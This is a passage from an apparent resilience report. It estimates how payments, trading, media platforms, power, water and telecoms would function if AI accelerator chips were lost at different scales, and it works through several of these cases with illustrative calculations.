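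| Step | Usual chip | Smallest loss that could stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Card makes its code | Microcontroller | Total |
| Phone pays instead of a card | System on a chip | Wide |
| Terminal sends the request | Microcontroller, or a system on a chip in Android terminals | Wide for Android terminals, total for most others |
| Acquirer and network pass it on | Server or mainframe CPU | Wide for many newer processors |
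| Bank checks the code | CPU and encryption chips | Total for most |
| Bank checks the balance | Server or mainframe CPU | Wide for many newer processors |
| Bank scores the payment for fraud | CPU, mainframe AI unit or GPU | Narrow if it uses a GPU |
| Clearing and settlement | Server or mainframe CPU | Wide for many newer processors |

### How banks score payments for fraud

A fraud model compares a payment with the customer's usual behaviour. If a card is used to buy petrol in Leeds and then jewellery in Lima 20 minutes later, the model gives the second payment a high fraud score. Card issuers have used neural networks for this since the early 1990s, long before anyone trained them on GPUs. Many banks also use decision trees, which apply a series of yes-or-no tests to the payment and take very little computing.

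Some banks score payments for fraud on the AI units built into their IBM mainframes. IBM (2025) says its newest mainframe, the z17, can calculate up to 450 billion fraud scores a day with a response time of one millisecond. IBM extrapolated that figure from an internal test on a synthetic model, so a real bank might get less. It is still about 13 times the z17's maximum of 35 billion transactions a day, as reported in American Banker's *IBM's latest mainframe comes with AI accelerators*. IBM puts the daily total for mainframes in general at 12.6 billion transactions, so few banks could need close to the full capacity.

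Those banks could still score payments after a narrow loss, but without IBM's separate Spyre cards. Tom's Hardware's *IBM boosts mainframes with 50% more AI performance* describes fraud checks that combine traditional machine learning with a language model. A bank that ran the language model on Spyre would lose that part of the check.

Banks that score payments on GPUs would lose more than banks that don't. In 2020 Nvidia described a fraud detection model at American Express that had to answer within two milliseconds, which it could do on GPUs but not on CPUs. Without GPUs the model would miss that limit, although American Express could still use a simpler model or allow more time.

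The size of the model largely determines whether a CPU can replace an accelerator. Suppose a bank gets 5,800 payments a second at its busiest and its model needs 5 million multiplications to score each one. A CPU core that does 10 billion multiplications a second could score a payment in half a millisecond, so three cores could keep up. A language model with 100 million parameters, reading a 100-word description of the payment, would need about 10 billion multiplications. The bank would then need 5,800 cores, and each payment would take a full second unless several cores shared the work.

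Moving a model to the CPU may not require much new software. IBM's mainframe software can run an imported model on either the CPU or the AI unit (IBM, 2025). Decision trees made with XGBoost weren't accelerated on IBM's primary mainframe operating system in 2023, according to slides from IBM (2023).

Banks used to run deep-learning models on less than 10% of high-volume transactions because the results took too long, according to Finextra's *IBM introduces real time AI for transaction processing*. Computation probably caused only part of the delay. A bank that kept its fraud model on a separate server also had to send the data there and wait for a reply, while the mainframe's own CPUs were busy processing payments.

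### When the score is missing

A bank's payment software normally waits a fixed time for a fraud score. If none arrives, it follows a rule the bank has set, such as approving small payments and refusing large ones from unfamiliar shops. Some banks may refuse all payments of a certain kind that lack a score. Their customers would have trouble paying on the first day, until staff changed the setting.

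The bank has to balance the cost of fraud against the cost of annoying honest customers. Let *p* be the probability that a payment is fraudulent, *A* its amount and *c* the cost of refusing a genuine one. Approving the payment costs the bank *pA* on average and refusing it costs *(1 − p)c*, so the bank should refuse when

*A > c(1 − p)/p*.

If a wrong refusal costs £5 and the model estimates a 2% chance of fraud, the bank should refuse any payment above £245. Without the model, the bank knows only the average fraud rate. If that rate is one payment in 1,000, the limit rises to £4,995, and the bank would approve a suspicious £1,000 payment that it would have refused with the model.

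Thieves would notice and might attempt more fraud. If fraud rose to one payment in 100, the bank's limit would fall to £495, and a customer buying a £600 sofa would have to phone the bank. These numbers are invented, but they show why a bank might approve nearly everything at first and lower its limits later. Fixed rules would help catch the most obvious fraud, such as the jewellery purchase in Lima.

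If a bank doesn't respond to a payment request, the card network decides on its behalf, using limits the bank has agreed in advance. In 2020 Visa introduced an AI version of this service that tries to predict what the bank would have decided. If the AI version needed a GPU, it would fail, but the network could go back to fixed limits.

It's hard to say how much extra fraud would get through. IBM cites an estimate by the consulting firm Celent that firms could catch another $190 billion of fraud a year by scoring every transaction on a z17 instead of a small sample. That is more than a third of Celent's $533 billion estimate for banking, card and payment fraud in 2024. But the $190 billion is a projection, and IBM sells the machines and commissioned a Celent report on the subject. The projected benefit also comes from a chip in the z17 that would survive a narrow loss. The extra fraud would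 mainly affect banks that rely on GPUs or hosted models, and they could reduce it by refusing more payments.

### Exchanges and fast trading

A stock exchange uses a program called a matching engine to pair buyers with sellers. Suppose one seller offers 200 shares at £10.00 and another offers 100 at £10.01. An order to buy 250 shares at up to £10.02 takes all 200 of the cheaper shares and 50 of the others, leaving 50 at £10.01 for the next buyer.

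An exchange's matching engine has to process orders for a share in sequence, because each order changes what is available to the next one. A GPU's ability to run thousands of calculations in parallel does not help with this. Exchanges use fast CPUs, sometimes with FPGAs to handle network traffic, and both would survive if only AI accelerators were destroyed.

The fastest trading firms don't use GPUs to place orders. An FPGA can read a price and send an order in well under a microsecond, because its circuits process the data as they arrive. Software on a CPU typically takes a few microseconds. Just sending data to a GPU and getting an answer back can take longer than that. If only chips with AI circuits were destroyed, the only trading FPGAs lost would be the newer ones that have such circuits.

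GPUs matter more to market makers, which offer to buy and sell the same share all day and earn the small difference between the two prices. They try to predict how the price will move over the next few seconds or hours, so that they don't buy just before it falls. XTX Markets, a London trading firm, has said its research cluster has more than 25,000 GPUs.

A cluster like that trains new prediction models and tests them on old market data. A finished model small enough to run on CPUs could keep trading after a narrow loss, as the Ethereum bots did during AI outages. But its predictions would gradually get worse as other traders changed their behaviour. Market makers would protect themselves by offering fewer shares or by widening the gap between their buying and selling prices. Firms that calculate live predictions on GPUs would have to take these steps immediately.

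There is less evidence for this than for the survival of payments, because trading firms keep their models secret and no market has ever lost all its GPUs. Firms with good CPU-based models might take business from other firms, which would limit the damage. Small investors would probably trade less, as they seem to have done during the ChatGPT outages of 2023.

A middle loss would also destroy the graphics cards that many traders use to run four or more monitors. Those whose PCs also have a built-in GPU could keep working, but perhaps with only two or three screens.

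### Derivatives and risk

A derivative is a contract whose value depends on the price of something else. For example, a call option gives its owner the right to buy a share at a fixed price *K* on a certain date. If the share is worth *S* on that date, the option pays *S − K*, or nothing if *S* is below *K*.

One way to value the option is to simulate thousands of possible futures for the share, called paths. In the standard model, the price at the end of each path is

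*S = S₀ · exp((r − σ²/2)T + σ√T · Z)*.

*S₀* is today's price, *r* is the interest rate, *σ* measures how much the price tends to vary in a year, *T* is the time in years and *Z* is a random number from a bell curve. The computer calculates the option's payout on each path, takes the average and multiplies it by *e^(−rT)*, because money paid later is worth less today.

An option this simple doesn't need simulation, since economists published an exact formula for it in 1973. But many contracts depend on several prices at once, or on the route a price takes as well as its final value. For those, the computer divides each path into short steps and draws a new random number for each step. The paths are independent, so a GPU can calculate thousands at once. As in radiotherapy planning, halving the random error takes four times as many simulations.

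Published GPU speed-ups depend heavily on what the GPU is compared with. In 2010 researchers at Oxford reported that GPUs ran several advanced simulation methods 35 to 500 times as fast as a program using a single CPU thread. The same year, Intel engineers tuned an option-pricing program for both a GPU and a CPU, used the whole CPU, and found the GPU only 1.8 times as fast. Intel's comparison is fairer than Oxford's because a bank that lost its GPUs would use all its CPU cores, though Intel had an obvious interest in the result. In 2011 Nvidia, which had the opposite interest, reported that JPMorgan's risk calculations for share derivatives ran 40 times as fast with GPUs. These tests used old chips, so a range of 2 to 40 is only a rough guide to what a bank would face today.

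Suppose a bank has 100,000 contracts, needs 10 microseconds of CPU time to value each one, and has 1,000 CPU cores free for ten hours each night. It could easily calculate its value at risk, the loss it should exceed on, say, only one day in 100. One method is to revalue every contract as if each of the last 500 days' price changes happened again tomorrow. That takes 50 million valuations, or about eight minutes on a single core. JPMorgan's managers were already getting a daily report of this sort at 4:15 p.m. in the early 1990s.

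Estimating what the bank would lose if its trading partners went bankrupt takes much more work, because the bank has to know what each contract might be worth on many future dates. With 5,000 paths and 100 dates, this requires 50 billion valuations, or about 139 core-hours. The bank also needs to know how the result would change if, for example, an interest rate rose. Repeating the calculation for 200 such changes brings the total to about 27,900 core-hours, but the bank has only 10,000 available overnight.

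The bank could finish about 72 of the 201 runs and leave the less important ones for the weekend, or it could cut the number of paths to a quarter and finish all the runs in seven hours, with twice the random error. Either way, it would have usable figures in the morning but no full update during the day. Traders who now check how a large deal affects the bank's risk before agreeing to it would have to use the previous night's figures, and their managers would probably limit them to smaller positions.

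A bank whose software runs only on GPUs would have to use simpler methods until its programmers rewrote the software. Some banks could use FPGAs instead, as JPMorgan once did to cut a calculation on its credit derivatives from eight hours to 238 seconds.

### What the surveys of AI use show

Regulators have surveyed financial firms about their use of AI, which is related to their dependence on accelerators but isn't the same thing. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a survey run with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), has the latest British figures. Of the 196 firms that responded, 86% use AI, compared with 75% in 2024. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) warns that the comparison needs care because the mix of firms and the scope of the questions changed, and that most of the detailed results come from only 105 firms.

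The regulators' 86% figure is much too high for the industry as a whole. In a broader survey from early 2025, cited in the UK government's *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan*, only 21% of financial and real-estate firms had adopted AI. Small firms are less likely to use it. But large banks handle most of the money, so the 86% figure may be more useful for judging what an accelerator loss would disrupt.

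Most uses of AI aren't essential to the firms that have them. In a 2024 survey, 118 UK financial firms rated 16% of their AI uses as highly important to their business and nearly two-thirds as of low importance, according to Finextra's *AI adoption in UK FS sector grows but understanding lags*.

Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026) reports that third parties supply 39% of firms' AI systems but 53% of the highly material ones. The three largest cloud and computing providers account for 79% of reported relationships, and the three largest providers of hosted models for 54%. Firms described many of their cloud relationships as critical and hard to replace, but only a minority had tested a plan for leaving the provider.

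After a narrow loss, even a tested plan for moving an AI model to another cloud company would be of little use, because that company would have no GPUs either. Members of the Artificial Intelligence Consortium (2026), which advises the Bank of England and the FCA, have discussed a milder version of this problem, where firms struggle to respond to a disruption because so few companies supply computing power. The 53% doesn't measure dependence on accelerators, because some of the third-party systems in the survey may run on CPUs.

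Payments seem to depend very little on generative AI. The Financial Stability Board's *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025) describes "apparently limited use for critical functions" so far. The Board, an international body of regulators, also identifies specialised chips as the most concentrated part of the generative AI supply chain.

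The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) gives a stronger impression, describing AI as becoming "a central, structural component" of finance. But adoption figures can include many experiments. Reuters' *FSB urges banks to rein in AI agents* (2026) reports that 52% of respondents to a survey by the Cambridge centre were using AI agents, and more than half of those users were only running pilots.

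In the British survey, 80% of firms had deployed agents, but only 2% had given any of them broad autonomy. Lewis Silkin adds that fewer than 10% expected agents to make high-impact decisions, such as executing trades or starting payments, even counting planned deployments. Most agents make recommendations and a person decides. If they failed, staff would have more to read and customers might wait longer for an answer, but the payment system would not depend on instructions from agents.

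The FCA now expects firms to stress-test their AI systems, keep fallback options and know when they rely on a single model, according to The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026). To prepare for the loss of AI accelerators alone, a bank would have to go further and test whether it could work without any hosted model.

### What a wide loss would add

A wide loss would stop many payments before they reached a bank. Phones would fail, so people could not use payment apps or receive the codes that banks send to confirm online purchases. In China, where people use phone apps for most everyday shopping, many customers could pay only in cash. Plastic cards would still work, but not at shops whose terminals run Android on a system on a chip. Shops with simpler terminals might take cards if their tills and internet connections still worked.

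Getting cash would be difficult too. Most cash machines are built around a PC, and many of those PCs have a built-in GPU. Bank staff would also lose their PCs, so a branch might have cash but no way to look up a customer's balance.

Whether a bank's central computer survived would depend on its model. If the loss included processors with built-in AI units, it would destroy those in IBM's z16 and z17 mainframes, but not those in the z15 and earlier models, which have no such unit. A bank with an older mainframe could keep its accounts running. It might also keep its neural-network fraud checks, because IBM has a compiler that lets AI models use the ordinary vector instructions on mainframes as old as the z13. A bank that had replaced all its mainframes since 2022 would still have its records on disk, but no mainframe to process them.

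Some exchanges, card networks and central banks that settle payments would keep working and others would fail, depending on whether their processors have AI circuits. Even an exchange whose matching engine survived would receive few orders, because most traders and investors would have lost the PCs and phones they use to send them.

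## Media and online platforms

Television, radio and video streaming would mostly survive if only data-centre AI accelerators were destroyed. Media companies and online platforms use these chips mainly to generate pictures and text and to choose which posts and advertisements each person sees. Without the chips, the big platforms could still show people's posts, but they would be worse at choosing which ones to show and would probably earn less from advertising.

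### Making films and programmes

Software draws a computer-generated film shot by tracing millions of rays of light through a digital scene. A single frame can take hours, so studios spread the frames over a large group of servers called a render farm. Many farms still use CPUs, partly because a detailed scene may not fit in a GPU's memory. If a two-hour animated film has 172,800 frames and each takes a CPU server ten hours, a farm of 2,000 servers would finish in 36 days. A studio that had switched to GPUs could go back to CPUs if its software still supported them, but it might have to delay a release.

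Artists need GPUs more than the render farm does, because they have to see the scene change as they move a character's arm. After a middle loss, a CPU farm could finish rendering the shots that artists had already built, but the artists would struggle to build new ones.

Live television has a much tighter deadline, because at 50 frames a second a computer has 20 milliseconds to draw each frame. Some programmes put the presenter in a virtual studio, a three-dimensional set that a GPU redraws whenever the camera moves. Virtual studios have a hard dependence on GPUs, and a middle loss would end them, along with the more elaborate sports and election graphics. The equipment that cuts between cameras often uses FPGAs, most of which would survive. A news programme could still go out with a real desk and plain captions.

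Editors can cut and join clips on a CPU, especially with low-resolution copies. Colour correction and effects would take longer, and some editing programs won't run without a GPU.

AI video generators need accelerators. A loss that spared consumer graphics cards would stop the hosted generators, but people with good cards could still run smaller models at home. Existing AI-generated clips would still play because they are ordinary video files.

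### Compressing and streaming video

Uncompressed high-definition video takes about 1.5 billion bits a second, perhaps 300 times as much as a typical stream. To shrink it, an encoder divides each frame into blocks and searches earlier frames for similar ones. If a bus is crossing the screen, the encoder can store how far each piece has moved, plus any small differences, instead of storing the bus again. It then discards detail that viewers are unlikely to notice and packs the rest into as few bits as possible.

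The search makes encoding slow. Playing the video is much easier, because the viewer's device only has to follow the stored instructions. Most devices have a special circuit for this, but a CPU can do it too.

YouTube encodes each upload in several sizes and formats so that it will play on anything from an old phone to a large television. It used to do this on CPUs. *Warehouse-Scale Video Acceleration* (Ranganathan, Stodolsky and colleagues, 2021) describes the chip that replaced them, the video coding unit (VCU). The paper reports tests of the chip on two compression formats, H.264 and the newer VP9, which makes smaller files but takes more computation.

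| Machine | H.264, million pixels a second | VP9, million pixels a second |
|---|---|---|
| Server with two Intel CPUs | 714 | 154 |
| Server with four Nvidia T4 GPUs | 2,484 | No figure |
| Server with 20 VCUs | 14,932 | 15,306 |

YouTube describes its video coding unit (VCU) as a different kind of chip from GPUs and TPUs. Like other chips that only compress video, the VCU would survive everything except a total loss, so YouTube could keep accepting and encoding videos after losing every GPU.

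CPUs could take over if the VCUs were destroyed too. Data Center Knowledge's *Google's New Custom Data Center Chip Improves YouTube Videos* put uploads at more than 500 hours of video a minute in 2021, equivalent to 30,000 cameras filming at once. If every upload were ordinary high-definition video at 30 frames a second, encoding it in H.264 at six sizes would take about 4,800 of the CPU servers in the table, which is not many for a company as large as Google. Encoding everything in VP9 as well would take another 22,000.

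Without its video chip, the VCU, YouTube would probably go back to making VP9 versions of only the most popular videos, some time after upload. Ranganathan and colleagues found that VP9 from the VCU needed about 30% fewer bits than H.264 from a CPU for the same picture quality. Viewers switched back to H.264 would use about 43% more data or see a worse picture.

Netflix has far fewer videos to encode and can encode them before anyone watches. Encoding one season of *Stranger Things* took 190,000 CPU hours, or about an hour on 3,000 large servers, according to High Scalability's *The Eternal Cost Savings of Netflix's Internal Spot Market*. Intel (2024), which supplies the processors, says Netflix uses their built-in instructions to speed up encoding and runs it when fewer people are watching. A narrow loss would hardly affect Netflix's encoding.

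A streaming company that encodes on GPUs would have more trouble, especially with live channels, which must be encoded in real time. Going by the H.264 speeds in the table, it would need about three and a half CPU servers to replace each four-GPU server. It could use fewer servers by offering each channel in fewer resolutions.

Cloud gaming would stop. The game runs in a data centre, where a GPU draws each frame during play, so the provider has no stored video to send instead.

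### Choosing posts and advertisements

When someone opens its app, a social network may have millions of advertisements to choose from and less than a second to pick one. *KernelEvolve* (2025), a paper by engineers at Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, describes how the company narrows them down. A simple model searches millions of candidates and keeps thousands, a medium-sized neural network scores those and keeps hundreds, and a large network scores the hundreds in under 100 milliseconds.

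The scores are predictions, for example of how likely the person is to click. Suppose one advertiser offers £2 a click and another offers 60p. If this person has a 1% chance of clicking on the first advertisement and a 5% chance of clicking on the second, the first would earn 2p on average and the second 3p, so the platform should show the second. A platform that used only an average click rate of 2% for every advertisement would show the first and earn a third less.

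Feeds of posts work similarly. For each post, the ranking software predicts how likely the user is to click, like or comment, multiplies each prediction by a weight and adds up the results.

Meta does this scoring on Nvidia and AMD GPUs and on its own AI chip, MTIA. The models make hundreds of trillions of predictions a day for advertisements alone, in data centres that use hundreds of megawatts. CPU servers prepare some of the data, but a narrow loss would remove all the chips that run the large networks.

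Older models would be the obvious fallback. According to *KernelEvolve*, the traditional networks in the last stage need 0.2 to 2 billion calculations per request, while the newest kind needs about 80 billion. A CPU core that does 10 billion calculations a second would take 0.02 to 0.2 seconds per request with a traditional network and eight seconds with a new one. Meta could run many of its smaller models on CPUs, but it would need a great many servers. The CPUs inside its accelerator servers wouldn't help much, because those servers have too little CPU power even to prepare the data.

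The newest models bring in only a little extra business. Meta (2026) says its largest advertising model, introduced on Instagram in late 2025, raised clicks by 5% and conversions, such as purchases, by 3% among the users it targeted. These are the company's own figures, from an article promoting the model, and they compare it with Meta's previous system, which was already very good. Going back to a system small enough for CPUs would reduce conversions by more than 3%, but nobody seems to have published an estimate. The loss would grow as advertisers launched new campaigns, because Meta would have no accelerators for retraining its models on data from those campaigns.

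### Feeds without ranking

A platform could also stop ranking posts and show the newest first. A CPU can sort a few hundred posts by date in well under a millisecond.

Platforms have tested chronological feeds on some of their users. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) collects the results. In a 2020 experiment, people with mostly chronological feeds spent 20% less time on Facebook and 10% less on Instagram over three months. Users whom Twitter (now X) had kept on a chronological feed since 2016 saw about 38% fewer posts a day.

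A seven-week experiment on X, summarised in *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026), found that moving people from a chronological feed to a ranked one increased their engagement, but moving people from a ranked feed to a chronological one had no comparable effect.

Income doesn't always fall as soon as use does. In February 2018 a Facebook researcher almost entirely switched off post ranking for 0.05% of users. Techdirt's *When Facebook Turned Off Its News Feed Algorithm* (2021), which relays a newsletter's account of the leaked results, says that people hid 50% more posts but spent longer scrolling in search of something interesting. They saw more advertisements while scrolling, so Facebook earned more. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2018 Facebook document, possibly about the same test, in which time spent had fallen by 3%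 after ten days and was still falling. If so, the extra income might not have lasted.

The 2018 test is a poor guide to what Facebook would earn without accelerators. It apparently changed only how posts were chosen and left the usual models to choose advertisements, whereas a narrow loss would disable the models for both. The chronological feeds in these experiments also usually kept some filters for poor-quality content, which may need accelerators too.

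The change would hurt short-video apps more. They mostly show videos by strangers, so sorting posts from followed accounts by date would leave many viewers with almost nothing to watch. An app could show everyone in a country the same list of popular videos, which a CPU can compile by counting views, but many people would soon get bored.

Chronological feeds have a mixed effect on public information. In the 2020 experiment, they increased the share of posts people saw from untrustworthy sources by 70% on Facebook and 20% on Instagram. But *Lower Quantity, Higher Quality* (2024), an audit of Twitter, found more links to news in the chronological feed than in the ranked one. During a flood, seeing the newest posts first might help people who already followed a reliable local source.

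### Search and moderation

A search engine keeps an index that lists the pages containing each word. To answer a search for "boiler repair Leeds", the engine finds the pages on all three lists and puts the most useful first. Google did this for more than a decade before it had any TPUs. Neural networks now help with the ranking, and hosted AI models write an answer above the links.

The AI-written answers in search results need accelerators and would disappear even if only accelerators were destroyed. Search engines should still return links, though perhaps in a worse order, and vague questions would get poorer results. Users would have to open the pages and read them. Companies that offer only AI answers and have no index of their own would have nothing to show.

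Losing content moderation could do more harm. Platforms catch known illegal images by calculating a short digital fingerprint of each upload and comparing it with a list, which CPUs can do. They use neural networks to find new violent or abusive material, and some also use language models to judge whether a post is a threat or a joke.

People couldn't take over all of this work. YouTube receives 500 hours of video a minute, so watching all of it would occupy 30,000 people at any moment, or about 126,000 staff working 40 hours a week. Simple software could instead check one frame from each second of video, using an image-recognition network that needs 4 billion multiplications per picture. This would take about 12,000 CPU cores, or fewer than 200 servers with 64 cores each.

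Moderation could continue without AI accelerators, but the simpler systems would miss more threats, coded language and new kinds of abuse. Platforms could partly compensate by delaying posts from new accounts or suspending live video, though both measures would also slow urgent warnings, such as a witness's report of a fire.

### News and emergency alerts

Radio needs very little computing, because a transmitter can broadcast a presenter's voice from a microphone. Most stations now play music and recorded reports from PCs, most of which would survive a narrow or middle loss. Television news would lose some of its graphics and perhaps its automatic captions. Deaf viewers rely on those captions in an emergency, so a station that lost them would need a person to type them.

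According to the US communications regulator, the FCC, officials send emergency warnings through a network run by the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), which can pass them directly to mobile phones or to broadcasters through the Emergency Alert System. *FCC Adopts New Rules to Modernize Emergency Alert System* lists the system's required participants, including every radio and television station. Many stations also monitor one another and repeat alerts, so a warning can spread even if the internet fails.

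Emergency alerts do not need AI accelerators. A broadcast alert begins with a burst of tones that carries about 520 bits a second, slow enough for a microcontroller to decode. Phone alerts are short text messages, though they still need a working mobile network. A forecaster who had lost an AI model might issue a storm warning later, but the alert systems would still deliver it.

A wide loss would destroy most phones and smart televisions, so nearly everything else in the industry would lose its audience. Some of YouTube's video chips would survive but be unusable because the main processors in their servers had failed. Simple battery radios would still work, but many newer car radios would not, because they share a system on a chip with the dashboard screen.

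The US has prepared some radio stations for other disasters. FEMA (2021) counted 77 that can start a national alert, and FEMA's *National Public Warning System (NPWS) Primary Entry Point (PEP) Station Asset List* says they have backup communications and generators and can directly reach more than 90% of the population. After a wide loss, an engineer might have to bypass a dead PC or digital mixing desk and connect a microphone more directly to the transmitter. Radio World's *Broadcasters of All Sizes Share Ideas for the Future of EAS* describes a station in Asheville, North Carolina, that stayed on the air after Hurricane Helene in 2024 while its staff were trapped inside without mains power or water.

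A proposed rule could make emergency alerts more vulnerable to widespread failure. Stations now have to process alerts on a dedicated box, but the FCC is considering letting them use software instead, according to TV Technology's *FCC to Vote on Strengthening Cybersecurity Rules for Emergency Alerts*. A station that replaced a simpler box with software on a new server could lose the ability to process alerts if the server's processor had AI circuits. Some of the boxes are built around PC parts, though, and may be no safer than a server.

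| Service | Narrow loss | Middle loss | Wide loss | Main harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film effects | Continue on CPU farms | Artists lose most workstations | Nearly all stop | Income |
| Live 3D graphics | Mostly work | Stop | Stop | Income |
| Hosted AI video and AI search answers | Stop | Stop | Stop | Income |
| Streaming | Mostly works, with fewer sizes from some companies | Same as narrow | Few people can watch | Income, and public information after a wide loss |
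| Ranking of posts and advertisements | Simpler models or newest first | Same as narrow | Few people can use the platforms | Mostly income |
| Search links | Work, in a worse order | Same as narrow | Few people can search | Public information |
| Moderation | Misses more | Same as narrow | Few people can post | Public safety |
| Television news | Works | Works with plainer graphics | Many studios and most sets fail | Public information |
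| Radio | Works | Works | Some stations and simple receivers work | Public information |
| Emergency alerts | Work | Work | Reach people mainly by radio | Public safety |

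## Industry, power, telecoms and transport

Homes would still have water, electricity and a phone signal if every data-centre accelerator failed, because microcontrollers, CPUs and dedicated radio chips run the equipment that supplies them. Accelerators matter more in machines that recognise objects in camera images, such as picking robots and driverless taxis. Most of these machines carry their own chips, so usually only a middle or wide loss would stop them.

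### The layers of a plant

In a factory or power station, sensors measure things such as temperature and pressure, and actuators such as valves and motors change them. A rugged computer called a programmable logic controller (PLC) reads the sensors, applies fixed rules and sends commands to the actuators many times a minute. Operators use supervisory screens to see readings from all the PLCs and change the targets. Planning software schedules production and maintenance.

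Dangerous plants also have a safety system with its own sensors, logic and valves. If the pressure in a reactor passes a limit, the safety system shuts off the feed, whatever the PLC is doing. NIST, the US standards agency, says that engineers often keep this system independent so that a failure of the ordinary controls can't disable it.

*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), guidance from the US cybersecurity agency CISA and agencies in six other countries, lists ways that plants use or could use AI at each layer. The table combines that list with the chips each layer usually contains.

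| Layer | Usual chip | AI uses in CISA's list | Smallest loss that could stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensors and actuators | Microcontroller, or none | Supplying data to train models | Total |
| PLCs | Microcontroller or small CPU | Spotting faults, balancing loads | Total for most, wide for those built like PCs |
| Safety system | Several microcontrollers, or simple relays | None | Total for most |
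| Supervisory screens | PC | Early warning of equipment trouble | Wide |
| Planning software | Server CPU | Predicting repairs, office work with language models | Wide for many newer servers |

Some modern programmable logic controllers (PLCs) run small AI models trained elsewhere. Siemens has sold a plug-in AI module for one of its PLC families. A middle loss would destroy the module, but the PLC could still run its ordinary program.

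### One control loop

Suppose a PLC has to keep the water in a tank 3 metres deep. Ten times a second, it reads the depth, subtracts it from 3 metres to get the error *e*, and sets the inlet valve to

*opening = b + Pe + QS*.

Here *b* is the valve's normal opening and *S* is the total of past errors, each multiplied by how long it lasted. Engineers choose *P* and *Q* when they set up the tank. If *b* is 40%, *P* is 100 percentage points per metre and the water is 10 cm too low, the second term adds 10 points and the valve opens to 50%.

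The last term corrects errors that persist. If a partly blocked pipe keeps the water 10 cm low for a minute, *S* reaches 6 metre-seconds. With *Q* at 0.5, the valve opens another 3 points and keeps opening until the water is back at 3 metres.

Each update takes about ten arithmetic steps, so ten updates a second take about 100. A microcontroller that does 50 million steps a second could do the arithmetic for half a million tanks. A GPU would not help, because the valve takes seconds to move.

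The PLC would also keep the tank at 3 metres if the supervisory screens stopped working. Operators would have to walk to the tank to check it or change the target. NIST recommends designing plants to step down in this way, from full automation to a mode where operators do more, and then to manual control.

### Electricity

A protective relay disconnects a power line when a fault, such as a fallen tree, makes the current dangerously high. It should act quickly on a large fault but wait a little on a small overload, which may pass. A widely used international standard sets the delay in seconds at

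*t = 0.14m / ((I/I₀)^0.02 − 1)*.

*I* is the current, *I₀* is the level at which the relay starts timing, and *m* is a setting that engineers choose. If *m* is 0.1, the relay disconnects the line after about 1 second when the current is twice *I₀*, and after 0.3 seconds when it is ten times *I₀*. A microcontroller can easily calculate this delay, and older relays produce a similar one with a rotating metal disc. Relays usually have their own programming, according to NIST, so they can act without instructions from the control centre.

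Power stations also adjust automatically to small changes in demand. When people use more electricity than the stations supply, the generators slow down slightly, and a controller at each station lets in more steam, gas or water. Control room operators then decide which stations should run over the next few minutes and hours, using software that runs mainly on CPUs.

AI helps grid operators plan. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), a paper from ERCOT, the company that runs most of the Texas grid, describes machine learning that improves forecasts and gives operators recommendations during critical moments. Choi's *Control Room of the Future* presents a US national laboratory's tool that uses a language model to help operators deal with alarms. The tool runs on the control centre's own hardware, so it might survive a narrow loss of accelerators.

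Grid companies could replace a lost AI forecast with an older statistical one, but they would need more spare capacity. For example, if an operator expects demand of 50,000 megawatts and keeps twice the typical forecast error in reserve, it needs 2,000 megawatts with an AI forecast that is typically wrong by 2%, and 3,000 with an older one that is typically wrong by 3%. Customers would pay to keep more power stations on standby, but they would lose power only if the grid was already short of capacity. On the first day, operators would also have to cope with a sudden fall in demand from data centres.

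### Water

Water treatment uses control loops much like the tank's. One loop measures the chlorine in water leaving the plant and adjusts the dosing pump, while others maintain the right flow through filters and pipes. Supervisory software connects these loops to pumping stations across a city.

Water companies use AI to predict demand, find leaks and run pumps when electricity is cheap. Without it, they would waste some water and money. Many towns store about a day's supply in reservoirs, which would give staff time to fix problems. A wide loss would be more serious because it would destroy most supervisory PCs. The PLCs would mostly keep running, but a company might not have enough staff to visit every pumping station.

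### Telephone networks

A mobile call travels by radio to a base station and then by cable to the core network, where servers check the customer's account and route the call. The core runs mostly on CPUs, and the routers that pass data along use dedicated chips.

Base stations do the hardest calculations. A phone's signal bounces off buildings, so several copies reach the antenna at slightly different times, mixed with signals from other phones. The station has to estimate how the signal changed on the way, undo the change and correct any remaining errors. On a typical 5G network, it handles a new slice of signal every half millisecond.

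Much of this work is matrix multiplication, so a GPU can do it. But Gerke writes in *NVIDIA will mit AI-RAN Mobilfunkmasten zu KI-Rechenzentren umbauen* that ordinary base stations mostly use purpose-built chips. Those chips would survive a narrow or middle loss.

In July, the Finnish equipment maker Nokia announced base-station equipment that runs its radio software on Nvidia GPUs, with pilots due at the end of 2026 and commercial sales in 2027 (Nokia, 2026). In October, T-Mobile made what the companies say was the first call through a commercial site of this kind, in Bellevue, Washington, according to TechRadar's *'This is a wow moment'*. Gerke reports that Deutsche Telekom, BT, Elisa and Orange are taking part in trials. For now, destroying every GPU would affect a few test sites and leave almost all mobile service intact.

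GPUs appeal to phone companies because they could add network capacity. Nokia says its AI software already lets networks carry over 20% more data on the same radio frequencies and will let them carry more than twice as much by 2028. TelecomTV's *Nokia spruces up its AI-RAN pitch with spectral efficiency claims* reports that these figures come from the company's internal tests and projections, and that the cost and power use are still in question. If the projection proves right, a phone company that relied on the extra capacity could lose half its total capacity in busy areas when the GPUs failed. Calls and texts need little data and could still get through, but video might not.

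The effect would also depend on where the GPUs were. Network World's *Why enterprises should care about Nokia's AI-RAN platform* lists plug-in cards, separate units and cloud servers among Nokia's options. A card in a cabinet at the mast would survive a narrow loss, but if a phone company moved the processing for 100 masts to GPUs in a data centre, the same loss could put all 100 out of service.

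Nokia told analysts that it isn't dropping its purpose-built equipment, so networks will probably contain both kinds for years. AI in a base station doesn't have to run on a GPU. TechRadar describes a T-Mobile trial in New York in which an AI model ran on Ericsson chips and raised download speeds at peak hours by 16%. If such a chip has AI circuits next to its CPU, the base station would survive a middle loss but not a wide one.

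### Inspection cameras and robots

Factories use cameras to find scratches, missing screws and badly printed labels. Older systems follow rules, such as measuring whether a label is straight, and run on CPUs. Newer systems use neural networks, often on a PC with a graphics card. Some of these newer systems instead use a system on a chip inside the camera, and would keep working after a middle loss.

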